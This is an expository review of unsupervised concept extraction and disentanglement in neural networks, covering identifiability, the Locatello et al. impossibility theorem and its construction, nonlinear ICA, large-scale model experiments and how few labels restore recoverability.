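# The limits of unsupervised concept extraction: why meaningful attributes cannot be recovered fully without labels

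## What a concept is inside a network, and what it means to recover one

Concept extraction is part of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the label "zebra", by computing long lists of numbers in one layer after another. People can learn very little from these numbers alone, so researchers want to describe them in terms of concepts, which are attributes that people can recognise and name, such as stripes, the colour red or the topic of tennis. The aim of concept extraction is to work out which patterns in the numbers correspond to which concepts.

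There are two broad ways to look for a concept in a network. Researchers can choose a concept beforehand, collect examples that show it and examples that don't, and look for the difference in the network's numbers. Or an algorithm can search the numbers for structure without any such examples, and people can inspect the results afterwards. Working without labels is appealing because labels cost money and people may not think of the right ones. But a well-known result in machine learning suggests that without labels, or assumptions that can replace them, the search isn't guaranteed to find meaningful attributes. How widely that result applies depends a good deal on what one means by a concept and by recovering it.

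### Activations, directions and scores

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the image classifier VGG-16, which takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. At a late layer, the network has reduced the picture to a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each, or 25,088 in all. The 512 numbers at any one position depend on a square of 164 by 164 pixels of the picture, so one can study them as the activation for that patch alone. One can study the activations for parts of a sentence in the same way.

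A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) treats interpretation geometrically. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are its own numbers, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts, and nobody has a full list of those. An interpretation is a function from the network's space to the human one. Kim and colleagues do not expect this function to be perfect, and they accept that it will never cover every concept people have. They choose a linear function, the simplest kind, so each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's space.

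A direction is a weighted combination of a network's coordinates, and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Some researchers have taken the simpler approach of matching concepts to single units. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe a method called Network Dissection, which takes a set of labelled concepts and checks how well each unit of an image network lines up with each of them. But a concept can also correspond to several units together. And according to Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, a single coordinate typically represents a combination of several human-interpretable features. Representing concepts as directions allows for both cases.

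The choice rests on some evidence as well as convenience. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which linear classifiers trained on activations found meaningful directions, and similar findings for the vectors that language systems use to represent words. But the choice is still a modelling assumption. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, define a concept only "loosely", as a vector that represents the activations of the relevant inputs. Gupta and Narayanan list several methods for concepts that no flat boundary in activation space can separate from their opposites.

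To score an activation for a concept, one takes its inner product with the concept's direction, multiplying each coordinate of the activation by the matching coordinate of the direction and adding the results. Suppose that a layer had only three numbers and that the direction for "striped" was (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. An image with activation (2, 0, 1) gets a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. An image with activation (0, 3, 0.5) gets only 0.4, although its activation is longer, because most of that length comes from the second coordinate, where the direction is 0. Yeh and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so that only its orientation affects the score; the two scores become about 0.89 and 0.13. They also set a threshold and discard any score below it, on the grounds that a low score means only that the input is not close to the concept, not that the concept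 is slightly present.

Scores for different concepts need not be independent. Kim and colleagues note that the directions for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. An activation that scores high on one will therefore tend to score higher or lower than usual on the other.

The formula can score every input along any direction, and a space of 512 dimensions has infinitely many directions of length 1. The formula doesn't determine which of them represent meaningful concepts, so those have to be selected some other way. Even a randomly chosen set of images yields a direction when treated as examples of a concept, which is why Kim and colleagues added a statistical test to their method.

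### Two sources of directions

A predefined concept can be recovered from labelled examples. TCAV (Kim and colleagues) trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped images, for example, from those for random images, and takes the perpendicular to the boundary as the direction for "striped". It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". The person who picks the images decides which concept the direction stands for, and also limits what the method can find. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the space of concepts one might test is unlimited, or in some settings unclear, and that people may fail to pick the right ones.

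Concept discovery uses no concept labels and relies instead on some regularity in the activations. Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and treats each group as a candidate concept. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Both methods return unnamed features, which are clusters in ACE and directions in a sparse autoencoder.

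People then have to name the features, which brings human judgment back in. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) describe the usual procedure for representations learned without supervision as collecting or constructing inputs with known concepts, feeding them in, and looking for features that match. Discovery "without labels" therefore means that labels play no part in choosing the features, and it does not guarantee that any of those features is worth naming.

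### The claim

The claim that such features cannot be recovered without labels comes from the neighbouring field of representation learning. Since the early 2010s, researchers there have tried to train models whose internal coordinates correspond to the separate causes of the data. *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review and an early statement of this aim, treats complex data as the product of many interacting sources, such as the objects in a scene and their shadows, and holds that these "explanatory factors" tend to change independently of one another. A factor here is one of the underlying variables assumed to have generated the data. Factors are latent, meaning that the data do not show them directly. A latent dimension is a coordinate of the learned representation that one hopes will match a factor. A representation is entangled if it mixes the factors, so that a change in one of them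 shifts several coordinates.

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues published a theorem about the limits of this programme. Yeh and colleagues summarise the result as "meaningful latent dimensions cannot be acquired in a completely unsupervised setting". They infer that discovery needs inductive biases, which are preferences built into a method that make it choose one solution among those that fit the data equally well. Their 2022 review repeats the point in almost the same words.

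The meaning of this sentence depends mostly on the words "completely" and "meaningful". Yeh and colleagues also propose a discovery method in the same paper, and they describe the trained classifier they study as a source of "indirect supervision", so "completely" leaves room for anything between full labelling and no information at all. "Meaningful" could refer to the factors that produced the data or to the ideas a reader has. The theorem is about the factors, but someone who wants to explain a network to a doctor presumably cares about the ideas.

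### Identifiability

Technically, the question is whether the features are identifiable. In classical statistics, a model is identifiable if an unlimited supply of data would determine its parameters completely. If two different answers fit unlimited data equally well, neither more examples nor more careful measurement can decide between them.

Squires and Ravikumar adapt the idea to concept extraction. In their sense, a model combines a distribution over hidden concepts with a rule by which the concepts produce the observed activations. Together these imply a distribution of activations, which is all that researchers can check against the data. The model is identifiable if every other model under consideration that implies the same distribution of activations is equivalent to it. Identifiability therefore depends on which models the assumptions allow and which differences between models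 don't count. Researchers normally treat two solutions as equivalent if they differ only in the order or scale of their features.

Their smallest example of a failure has two possible observations, u and v, each of which occurs half the time. Suppose u means that a certain unit in the network is active and v means that it is silent. Two models, here called the noisy model and the one-to-one model, account for these frequencies.

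| | Noisy model | One-to-one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and their frequencies | a: 3/4, b: 1/4 | c: 1/2, d: 1/2 |
| What each state produces | a gives u with chance 2/3 and v with chance 1/3; b always gives v | c always gives u; d always gives v |
| Overall frequency of u | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hidden state after observing u | a for certain | c for certain |
| Hidden state after observing v | a or b, 1/2 each | d for certain |

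The entry for v under the noisy model follows from Bayes' rule. State a produces v in 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 of all cases, and state b produces it in another 1/4, so the two states are equally likely given v. Under the one-to-one model, v identifies the state with certainty. Renaming the states does not turn one model into the other, and no amount of data can distinguish them, because both predict that each of the two observations occurs half the time.

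Suppose the hidden state is whether an image contains stripes, with a and c standing for "stripes". A person who relies on the one-to-one model will conclude from a silent unit that the image has no stripes, but under the noisy model that conclusion is wrong half the time. Squires and Ravikumar describe the difference as a trade-off between two explanations of randomness, with more of it coming from the measurement in the noisy model and more from the world in the one-to-one model.

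If we assume that each hidden state produces exactly one observation, and that different states produce different ones, only the one-to-one model remains, though the names of its states can still be swapped. But no number of unlabelled observations can confirm this assumption, because they would look the same if it were false. A few labels would also settle which model is right, provided that the annotator can tell the hidden state. The annotator could check whether any of ten cases of v shares its state with the cases of u. Under the one-to-one model, none does. Under the noisy model, each does with probability 1/2, so the chance that none of the ten does is 1 in 1,024.

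Real activations have far more structure than a single on-off unit, which may or may not remove the ambiguity. The example shows only that a perfect fit to the data is not by itself evidence that a model's hidden states are real.

### Three demands on a recovered feature

"Recovering" a concept can mean several things. A method might find the same features every time it runs, the factors that generated the data, or the concepts a particular person has in mind. People who argue about unsupervised discovery sometimes have different meanings in mind, and can mistake a result about one for a result about another.

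Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, draw the line between the same answer and the true factors. Let f and f′ be the functions from inputs to features that two training runs produce, where both runs have reached the best possible value of the training objective. The method is statistically identifiable if some harmless change h always brings the two together, up to a small tolerance ε:

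‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε

Here h∘f′ means the features of the other run after the change h, and the inequality says that the remaining gap is at most ε for practically every input. Structural identifiability compares each run with the true factors u instead:

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε

In their phrase, statistical identifiability makes representations consistent, and structural identifiability makes them consistently "correct".

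If every run recovers the true factors up to a harmless change, then any two runs also match each other up to a harmless change. But runs can match each other without being correct, since they could all give the same wrong answer. Which changes count as harmless depends on the purpose. A guarantee "up to a rotation" may be enough for measuring how far apart two inputs are. It is little use for naming individual features, because a rotation can replace every axis with a mixture of axes. For naming features, we want a guarantee up to order, sign and perhaps scale.

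Consistency has a practical advantage over correctness, which is that one can measure it. In their paper on sparse autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues observe that nobody can check features against the true concepts without having access to those concepts, whereas anyone can train a model twice and compare. They call run-to-run stability a prerequisite: if it is poor, recovery of any ground truth must be poor as well. It works better as a way to reject a method than as a way to approve one. (One can even get perfect repeatability cheaply, by fixing the random seed, but that merely hides the other solutions that would have fitted equally well.)

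Marconato and colleagues also distinguish the generating factors from a person's concepts. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not describe, but they notice that it is red. On their account, redness does not cause the apple's appearance, so it is not a generating factor, even though it is the concept nearly everyone would use. Conversely, a colour-blind observer may be unable to tell apart wavelengths that helped produce the image. Concepts also vary between people. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient.

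Marconato and colleagues also propose a test for whether a feature can be given a concept's name. In the test, a person turns knobs that each control one concept and watches how the features change. A feature should take a knob's name only if it responds to that knob alone and moves steadily in one direction as the knob turns. They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, the usual goal of representation learning. The second is an additional requirement. A feature that depends only on size, but reads 3 for small objects, 1 for medium and 2 for large, is perfectly disentangled and still hard for anyone to recognise as size.

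A toy case shows how the three demands come apart. A red lamp and a green lamp shine on a white wall, and a camera records the strength of each, r and g. An experimenter chooses the settings for every photograph and tends to turn both lamps up together, so that r and g each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. An algorithm now looks for the direction along which the recordings vary most, and then for the one at right angles to it. It returns (r + g)/√2, with variance 1.5, and (r − g)/√2, with variance 0.5. Apart from their signs these are the only directions that satisfy the rule, so every run gives the same answer. Neither of them is a lamp. Turning up the red lamp alone moves both features, which makes the representation entangled with respect to the lamps. (If the experimenter had set the lamps independently, the variance would be 1 in every direction, the rule would have had no preference,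 and even the agreement between runs could have gone.)

A better algorithm might return r and g themselves, which are the true factors. But a person looking at the wall sees a colour and a brightness. When r is 1, the wall is red if g is 0, orange if g is around a half, and yellow if g is 1. The feature for the red lamp therefore does not determine by itself whether the wall looks red, which depends on the ratio of r to g. The algorithm that missed the lamps did better in one respect, because r + g is close to what the person would call brightness. So meeting a later demand does not always mean meeting the earlier ones. Recovering the true factors guarantees consistency, but a feature can match a person's concept without matching any factor.

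The same difficulty occurs in real systems. *SCAN* (2017) describes a model that links images to symbols for visual concepts. Its developers found it hard to get disentangled representations of the colours of floors, walls and objects from images that stored colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). According to the paper, the intuitive human notion of colour is closer to hue, one of the three coordinates in the alternative system HSV, and a smooth change in hue produces jumpy changes in the RGB values. The developers converted the images to HSV before training, which kept the number of coordinates the same but described colour more as humans do. People therefore chose which description to use before any supposedly unsupervised learning began.

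The true factors depend partly on how people choose to describe the data. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) points out that a researcher who builds a test dataset can describe colours by RGB values, HSV values or categories, treat positions as continuous or binary, and split or merge factors at will. In the lamp example, somebody who had wired the lamps to one dial for the sum and another for the difference would have called those the factors, and the first algorithm would have succeeded with the same output.

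*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a study of models of motion perception, reports latent variables that were highly and equally informative about every Cartesian component of an observer's velocity. They looked badly entangled in these coordinates, with a disentanglement score of about 0.38. In polar coordinates, which describe velocity by speed and direction, the same variables turned out to encode only speed, and the score rose to about 0.81. Polar coordinates may well be the better description for an animal, which chooses a direction and a speed when it moves, but that argument relies on knowledge about animals that could not have come from the score.

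## The proof that unlabelled data cannot fix the factors

In the lamp and velocity examples, more than one description fitted the same data, and people had to choose between them on other grounds. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that, in general, no algorithm can find the right description from the data alone. For any set of independent factors, there is another set that mixes them all together and could have produced exactly the same data.

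### The theorem

The proof assumes that d factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), take random values, and that a generator then turns them into an observation x, such as an image. Researchers can see as many observations as they like, but never the factors.

Suppose that there are at least two factors, that they are independent, and that they have a probability density, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each taking the possible values of z onto themselves, that satisfy two conditions:

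P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, and for almost every u

The first condition means that the new list f(z) has the same distribution as the old list z, so its coordinates are also independent. The second condition, on slopes, means that a small change in any old factor changes every new coordinate. ("Almost every" excludes only a set of values with probability zero.) Locatello and colleagues call two such lists "completely entangled".

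### How the proof works

The proof requires a way to mix the factors that leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose there are two independent factors and each is uniform, meaning that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The possible pairs then fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees mixes the factors, but it produces a diamond, and the coordinates of a point in a diamond are not independent. If one is at its maximum, the other must be in the middle of its range.

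Normal variables, the ones with a bell-shaped distribution, don't have this problem. Two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. So the proof turns the factors into normal variables, rotates those, and then turns the results back:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, gᵢ(zᵢ), the probability of a value no higher than the one observed. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever distribution the factor had.
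2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile. Call this conversion h.
3. Multiply the resulting list by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Such a matrix rotates the list, or reflects it, without changing its length.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

In symbols, f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h ∘ g, where the operations run from right to left.

Step 3 preserves the distribution because the density of d independent standard normal variables at a point v is exp(−‖v‖²/2)/(2π)^(d/2), which depends only on the length of v. The other steps handle each coordinate separately, so they can't introduce dependence between coordinates or mix the factors. By the chain rule, the slope of new coordinate i with respect to old factor j is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied and divided by nonzero slopes. No entry of A is zero, so every new coordinate depends on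 every old factor. Locatello and colleagues also show how to construct infinitely many suitable matrices. With two factors, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

Suppose that pictures of a round spot of light on a dark wall differ only in the spot's size and brightness, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Uniform factors are already percentiles, so step 1 changes nothing. Step 2 turns a size of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5 into (1.282, 0), because a standard normal variable is below 1.282 with probability 0.9 and below 0 with probability 0.5. A rotation by 45 degrees turns a pair (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), which here is (0.906, 0.906). A standard normal variable is below 0.906 with probability 0.818, so the new coordinates are (0.818, 0.818).

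| Size, brightness | As normal values | After the rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.282, 0 | 0.906, 0.906 | 0.818, 0.818 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.282, 1.282 | 0, 1.812 | 0.5, 0.965 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.282 | −0.906, 0.906 | 0.182, 0.818 |

Only the brightness changes between the second row and the third, but one new coordinate falls from 0.818 to 0.5 and the other rises from 0.818 to 0.965. Changing one new coordinate likewise changes both size and brightness. When both new coordinates are 0.5, the spot has medium size and brightness. Raising the first to 0.9 makes the spot larger and darker, with size 0.818 and brightness 0.182.

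### From the factors to the data

To extend this result from factors to observations, let G be the generator that draws a spot from its size and brightness. In an alternative model, the mixed coordinates f(z) are the real factors, and the generator is G ∘ f⁻¹, which undoes the mixing and then draws the spot. The mixed coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors, so the two models produce the same distribution of pictures.

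Suppose that a method returns the size and the brightness. It has separated the factors perfectly if those are the factors, but if the factors are the mixed coordinates, each feature it returns depends on both of them. The method receives the same pictures in either case and so returns the same features, which must be wrong for at least one of the two models.

More unlabelled data would not help. In a follow-up paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method, such as copying the labels of the most similar examples, approaches the right answer as labelled examples accumulate.

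### An older result about independent components

Statisticians had long known that something like this was true. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard example of separating the voices at a party using recordings from several microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, this is possible under fairly mild conditions. Nonlinear ICA allows the mixing to be any smooth, invertible function, and then independence is no longer enough to recover the sources.

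*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the negative result to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. The construction works on any two observed variables, such as people's height and weight. It replaces each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. Tall people are heavier on average, but a tall person is no more likely than a short one to be in the top tenth for their height. The percentile is therefore independent of height, and the two together contain all the original information. Height now looks like one of the independent components, but weight would look like one too if we kept it and replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight. The 2018 paper *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* describes this as the "absurd case" in which any observed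 variable could count as an independent component.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised the construction. They showed that there is always "an infinity of solutions" if nothing limits the mixing functions, and explained how to build families of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on this work, and Locatello and colleagues call their own result perhaps unsurprising. They claim that their explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other is new.

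Images have thousands of pixels but perhaps only a handful of factors. According to *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023), the Darmois construction does not directly yield a rival solution when there are more observed variables than factors. A change to the factors themselves, like the rotation in the proof, still yields one, because the argument doesn't depend on how many pixels the generator produces.

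### What the proof assumes

The argument's three main premises are that the factors are independent, that the researchers know only the distribution of the observations, and that the generator can be any function.

Independence looks like the least realistic premise. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, note that hair length and gender are clearly distinct concepts but often go together in photographs of faces. Yet dropping independence does not make the factors recoverable. Locatello and colleagues expected their result to extend to dependent factors, and the older construction shows how. Suppose the factors are height and weight. One can convert height to a percentile, and weight to a percentile among people of the same height. These two numbers are independent, so one can mix them as in the proof and then reverse the conversion.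 This gives a new pair of variables with exactly the joint distribution of height and weight, although each of them depends on both. Gresele and colleagues conclude that, for data without any order or side information, no assumption about the joint distribution of the factors is enough by itself. If anything, assuming independence makes the problem easier, since it excludes some rival models, though not enough to identify the factors.

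The theorem also requires the factors to have a density, which means that they vary continuously. The conclusion can fail for concepts that are closer to being on or off, as many are. Suppose that 30% of pictures show stripes and 20% show an indoor scene, independently of each other, and that each of the four combinations gives a recognisably different kind of picture. Then 56% of pictures show neither, 24% show only stripes, 14% show only an indoor scene and 6% show both. If two on-off factors are independent, the share with both times the share with neither must equal the product of the other two shares. Here 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.24 × 0.14, and no other way of pairing the four numbers works. So an analyst who knows only that there are two independent on-off factors can identify them, apart from their names. This relies on uneven frequencies. If both factors were present half the time, each kind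 would make up 25% of pictures, and "exactly one of stripes and indoors" would be as good a factor as "indoors". Random noise between the factors and the picture, as in the earlier noisy model, would also bring the ambiguity back.

Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that the Darmois construction depends on knowing only the distribution of the observations, which means treating them as separate draws with no order and no other information attached. In a video of the spot, the size might change slowly while the brightness flickers, and each mixed coordinate would then show both slow change and flicker. Independent sources must also be independent across different moments, and a wrong answer is less likely to satisfy these additional conditions.

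The proof relies mainly on the freedom of the generator. Suppose we allow only linear generators, in which every observed number is a weighted sum of the factors. For the uniform size and brightness, the rival generator has to convert percentiles to normal values and back. These conversions are curved, so the rival is no longer allowed. A plain rotation would be linear, but it would be detectable because it would turn the square into a diamond. This is roughly why linear ICA succeeds, as long as at most one source is normal. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen notes that the 1999 article also proposed an identifiable version of the nonlinear problem, obtained by "strongly restricting the nonlinearity".

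If the factors are normal, unlabelled data cannot fix them even when the generator is linear, because the proof then needs only a rotation and no conversions. Factor analysis, an old statistical method that explains many measurements by a few normal factors, has always had this problem. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, a normal distribution is completely determined by its means and covariances. For n variables there are only about n²/2 different covariances, too few to determine the n² unknown entries of the matrix that mixes the factors. The problem is worse for many recent models. Variational autoencoders, for example, which are networks that learn to compress data into latent variables and then rebuild it, usually assume that the latent variables are normal and also use very flexible generators.

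### Is the rival model too contrived?

Someone could accept the proof and still not take the rival model seriously. To draw a spot from the mixed coordinates, its generator first has to recover the size and brightness that the original generator started with. It does this by converting the coordinates to normal values, rotating these back by exactly 45 degrees and turning them into percentiles again. Gresele and colleagues call such solutions "non-generic", because the rival generator has the distribution of the factors built into it, which would be a strange coincidence if the factors and the generator had nothing to do with each other.

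This objection has some force, but the rival model isn't always more complicated. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, a paper from 2019, considers normally distributed factors and a generator that is a neural network. The first layer of the network multiplies the factors by a matrix of weights. If the factors are rotated, multiplying this matrix by the inverse rotation cancels the change. The resulting network is the same size and differs only in its first-layer weights. Even the sum of the squared weights, a common measure of a network's complexity, stays the same.

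Rival descriptions can also be natural ones. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field, whose position one can describe either by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and an angle from the centre. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, only the coordinates along the sides are independent, which would be a reason to prefer them. But if its positions are normally distributed around the centre, with equal spread in all directions, the two coordinates are independent, and so are the distance and the angle. Both descriptions are familiar and simple, so choosing the more natural one requires some idea of what is moving the ball.

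Gresele and colleagues also looked for a mathematical test of naturalness. They first examined a criterion from research on cause and effect, which requires the way a generator stretches or compresses space to be unrelated to the distribution of the factors. If the factors are uniform, every generator passes, because a uniform distribution has no peaks or troughs for the stretching to match. An analyst can always make the factors uniform by using percentiles, as Darmois did, so wrong models pass too. The researchers then proposed a criterion that requires different factors to change the observation in perpendicular directions. They proved that, for generators that preserve angles, this criterion excludes nearly all rotated alternatives if at least one factor is not normally distributed. But the proof also assumes that the true generator meets the criterion.

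Any preference for natural generators is also an inductive bias, and the unlabelled data cannot justify it. Locatello and colleagues therefore argue that a bias must single out one of the solutions that fit equally well, and that this solution must match the process that produced the data. If somebody drew the spots with software that has one control for size and another for brightness, a preference for treating these as separate factors will give the right answer. But if the pictures show a torch shining on a wall, the spot becomes larger and dimmer as the torch moves back. The torch's distance is then one of the factors, and a method that separates size from brightness will miss it.

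### How far the result reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible generator. Every method fails on some generators, but the one behind a particular collection of photographs need not be among them. A method that always returned size and brightness would need no labels to be right whenever those were the factors, but no one could confirm from the pictures alone that it was right. Both the 2019 paper and its longer successor, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), grant that the task may be possible in practice, because real generators may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. Whether existing methods have such a bias is an empirical question, which Locatello and colleagues studied by training more than 12,000 models.

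This also explains how a proof of impossibility can coexist with proofs that unsupervised recovery works. Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to "the prevailing impossibility claims". They prove that one can recover the factors without labels if, among other conditions, different factors have perpendicular effects on the observations. But they also write that this assumption "shifts the inductive bias" from the distribution of the factors to their effects. Their result contradicts the general claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with the theorem because they have replaced the theorem's premise of an unrestricted generator.

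The two lists of factors are also interchangeable in the proof. One could start from the mixed coordinates and arrive at size and brightness by the same steps, so the proof doesn't show which list people would find meaningful. We prefer size and brightness because people notice them when they look at a spot of light.

Yeh and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that nobody can acquire meaningful latent dimensions in a completely unsupervised setting. They treat the lack of a guarantee as an inability, and they replace the factors that generated the data with dimensions that mean something. Locatello and colleagues had already called the factors "semantically meaningful" in their informal description of the setting, but the proof doesn't use that description. Yeh and colleagues' inference that discovery needs inductive biases is better supported, although the theorem doesn't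 show that any particular bias is sufficient. The theorem also can't show whether a trained classifier, their own source of guidance, is good enough, because its setting contains only factors and observations.

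## How much supervision closes the gap

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods have a suitable bias. Their experiment is now dated, with small networks and simple images, but the results were discouraging enough that many researchers stopped trying to do without supervision and began to ask how little they needed.

### Twelve thousand models

The experiment compared six methods for learning disentangled representations. All six are variational autoencoders with an extra term in the training objective, such as a penalty on statistical dependence between the latent variables. Locatello and colleagues trained each method on seven datasets, with six strengths of this term and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed fixes the random numbers used in training, including the network's starting weights. All models had the same architecture and number of latent variables.

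The pictures showed simple shapes, cars or toys, and the researchers knew the factors behind each one, such as the position or orientation of the object. They could therefore score every model afterwards, using six different measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, looks at how much each latent variable reveals about each factor:

MIG = average over factors k of [I(v₁; zₖ) − I(v₂; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

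Here v₁ and v₂ are the latent variables that carry the most and the second most information about factor zₖ, I is the amount of that information, and H is the total there is to know about the factor. A model scores 1 if a single latent variable determines each factor and the others carry no information about it. The mixed coordinates for the spot of light in the proof would score 0, because by symmetry both carry the same amount of information about the size.

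On average, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. This is expected if many solutions fit about equally well and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches, although ordinary training failures would also produce some spread.

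### Finding the good runs

Some of the 12,600 models were well disentangled, but the researchers could tell which ones only by comparing the models with the true factors. As substitutes, they tried quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the error in rebuilding the pictures, and found no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores.

They also tried transferring good settings from one dataset to another. In each trial they drew a seed, a measure and a dataset at random and found the setting with the highest score. They then took a model with that setting but another seed, and checked whether it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. Across 10,000 trials, it did so 80.7% of the time when the measure and dataset stayed the same. This fell to 62.6% when the measure changed, 59.3% when the dataset changed and 54.9% when both changed. Choosing at random would give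 at least 50%, since ties count as successes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* repeated the test with an eighth dataset, photographs of a robot arm, and found 52.7% when both changed. For someone with a new dataset and no labels, settings that worked elsewhere are therefore not much help, and even with a good setting the choice of seed is left to luck.

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) replied in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that one can recognise the good runs because they resemble one another. Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking, trains several models with the same settings and different seeds. For each pair, it measures how closely each latent variable in one model corresponds to each in the other. A pair scores highly if the variables match one to one, regardless of order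 and sign, and each model receives the median of its pairwise scores.

In a test on 5,400 models, the method's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four label-based measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Comparing models across all settings raised this to 0.60. The label-based measures agreed with one another only a little better, at 0.67. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.54 means that two rankings agree on which of two models is better about 69% of the time, and 0.67 means about 74%. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels, but the correlation with the mutual information gap alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the dataset, the type of model and the version of the ranking.

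*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) notes that the ranking method assumes disentangled models resemble one another, because there is a single plausible way to disentangle the data, and entangled models differ. Duan and colleagues support both assumptions with earlier work suggesting that variational autoencoders, when they disentangle at all, tend to settle on the same solution. But this makes the shared solution a product of the models' bias. The algorithm that returned the sum and difference of the two lamps would get a perfect score, although neither feature corresponds to a single lamp. The ranking did well on these test datasets because the models' bias roughly matched the factors there, and checking that match required labels.

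Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that if only one run in a batch is good, it will score badly because no other run resembles it. They add that models that find only some of the factors often score higher than models that find them all. *A Sober Look* grants that the ranking may help people choose stable settings, but still calls unsupervised selection unsolved. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also calls it unsolved, and proposes comparing how models develop during training instead.

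### A few labelled examples

If the difficulty is recognising a good run, a handful of labels might be enough. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* by training more than 52,000 models on four datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples available. A hundred examples made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset. Each example was normally labelled with the value of every factor, so 100 pictures with five factors would take 500 annotations.

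In one part of the study, the researchers used labels only to choose among models trained without them. A hundred labelled examples were enough to pick out good runs and settings with two of the measures, including the mutual information gap. Another measure, which involves training a classifier for each factor, became much more reliable with 1,000. In the other part, the researchers used 90 of every 100 labelled examples for training, with a term that rewarded latent variables for matching the labels, and kept 10 for choosing a model. With 100 examples, this beat using labels for selection alone in 70.5% of trials. Training on the labelled pictures alone did worse, so the unlabelled pictures also helped.

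Training on rough labels also beat selection, in 64.8% of trials when the labels sorted each factor into at most five values and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. With only two of the factors labelled, the advantage disappeared at 100 examples (50.0%) and returned at 1,000 (62.6%). Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely. However, the labels came from the datasets' own records, and the researchers added the errors at random. Human annotators may make systematic errors, such as tending to call large spots bright, and those could be more harmful.

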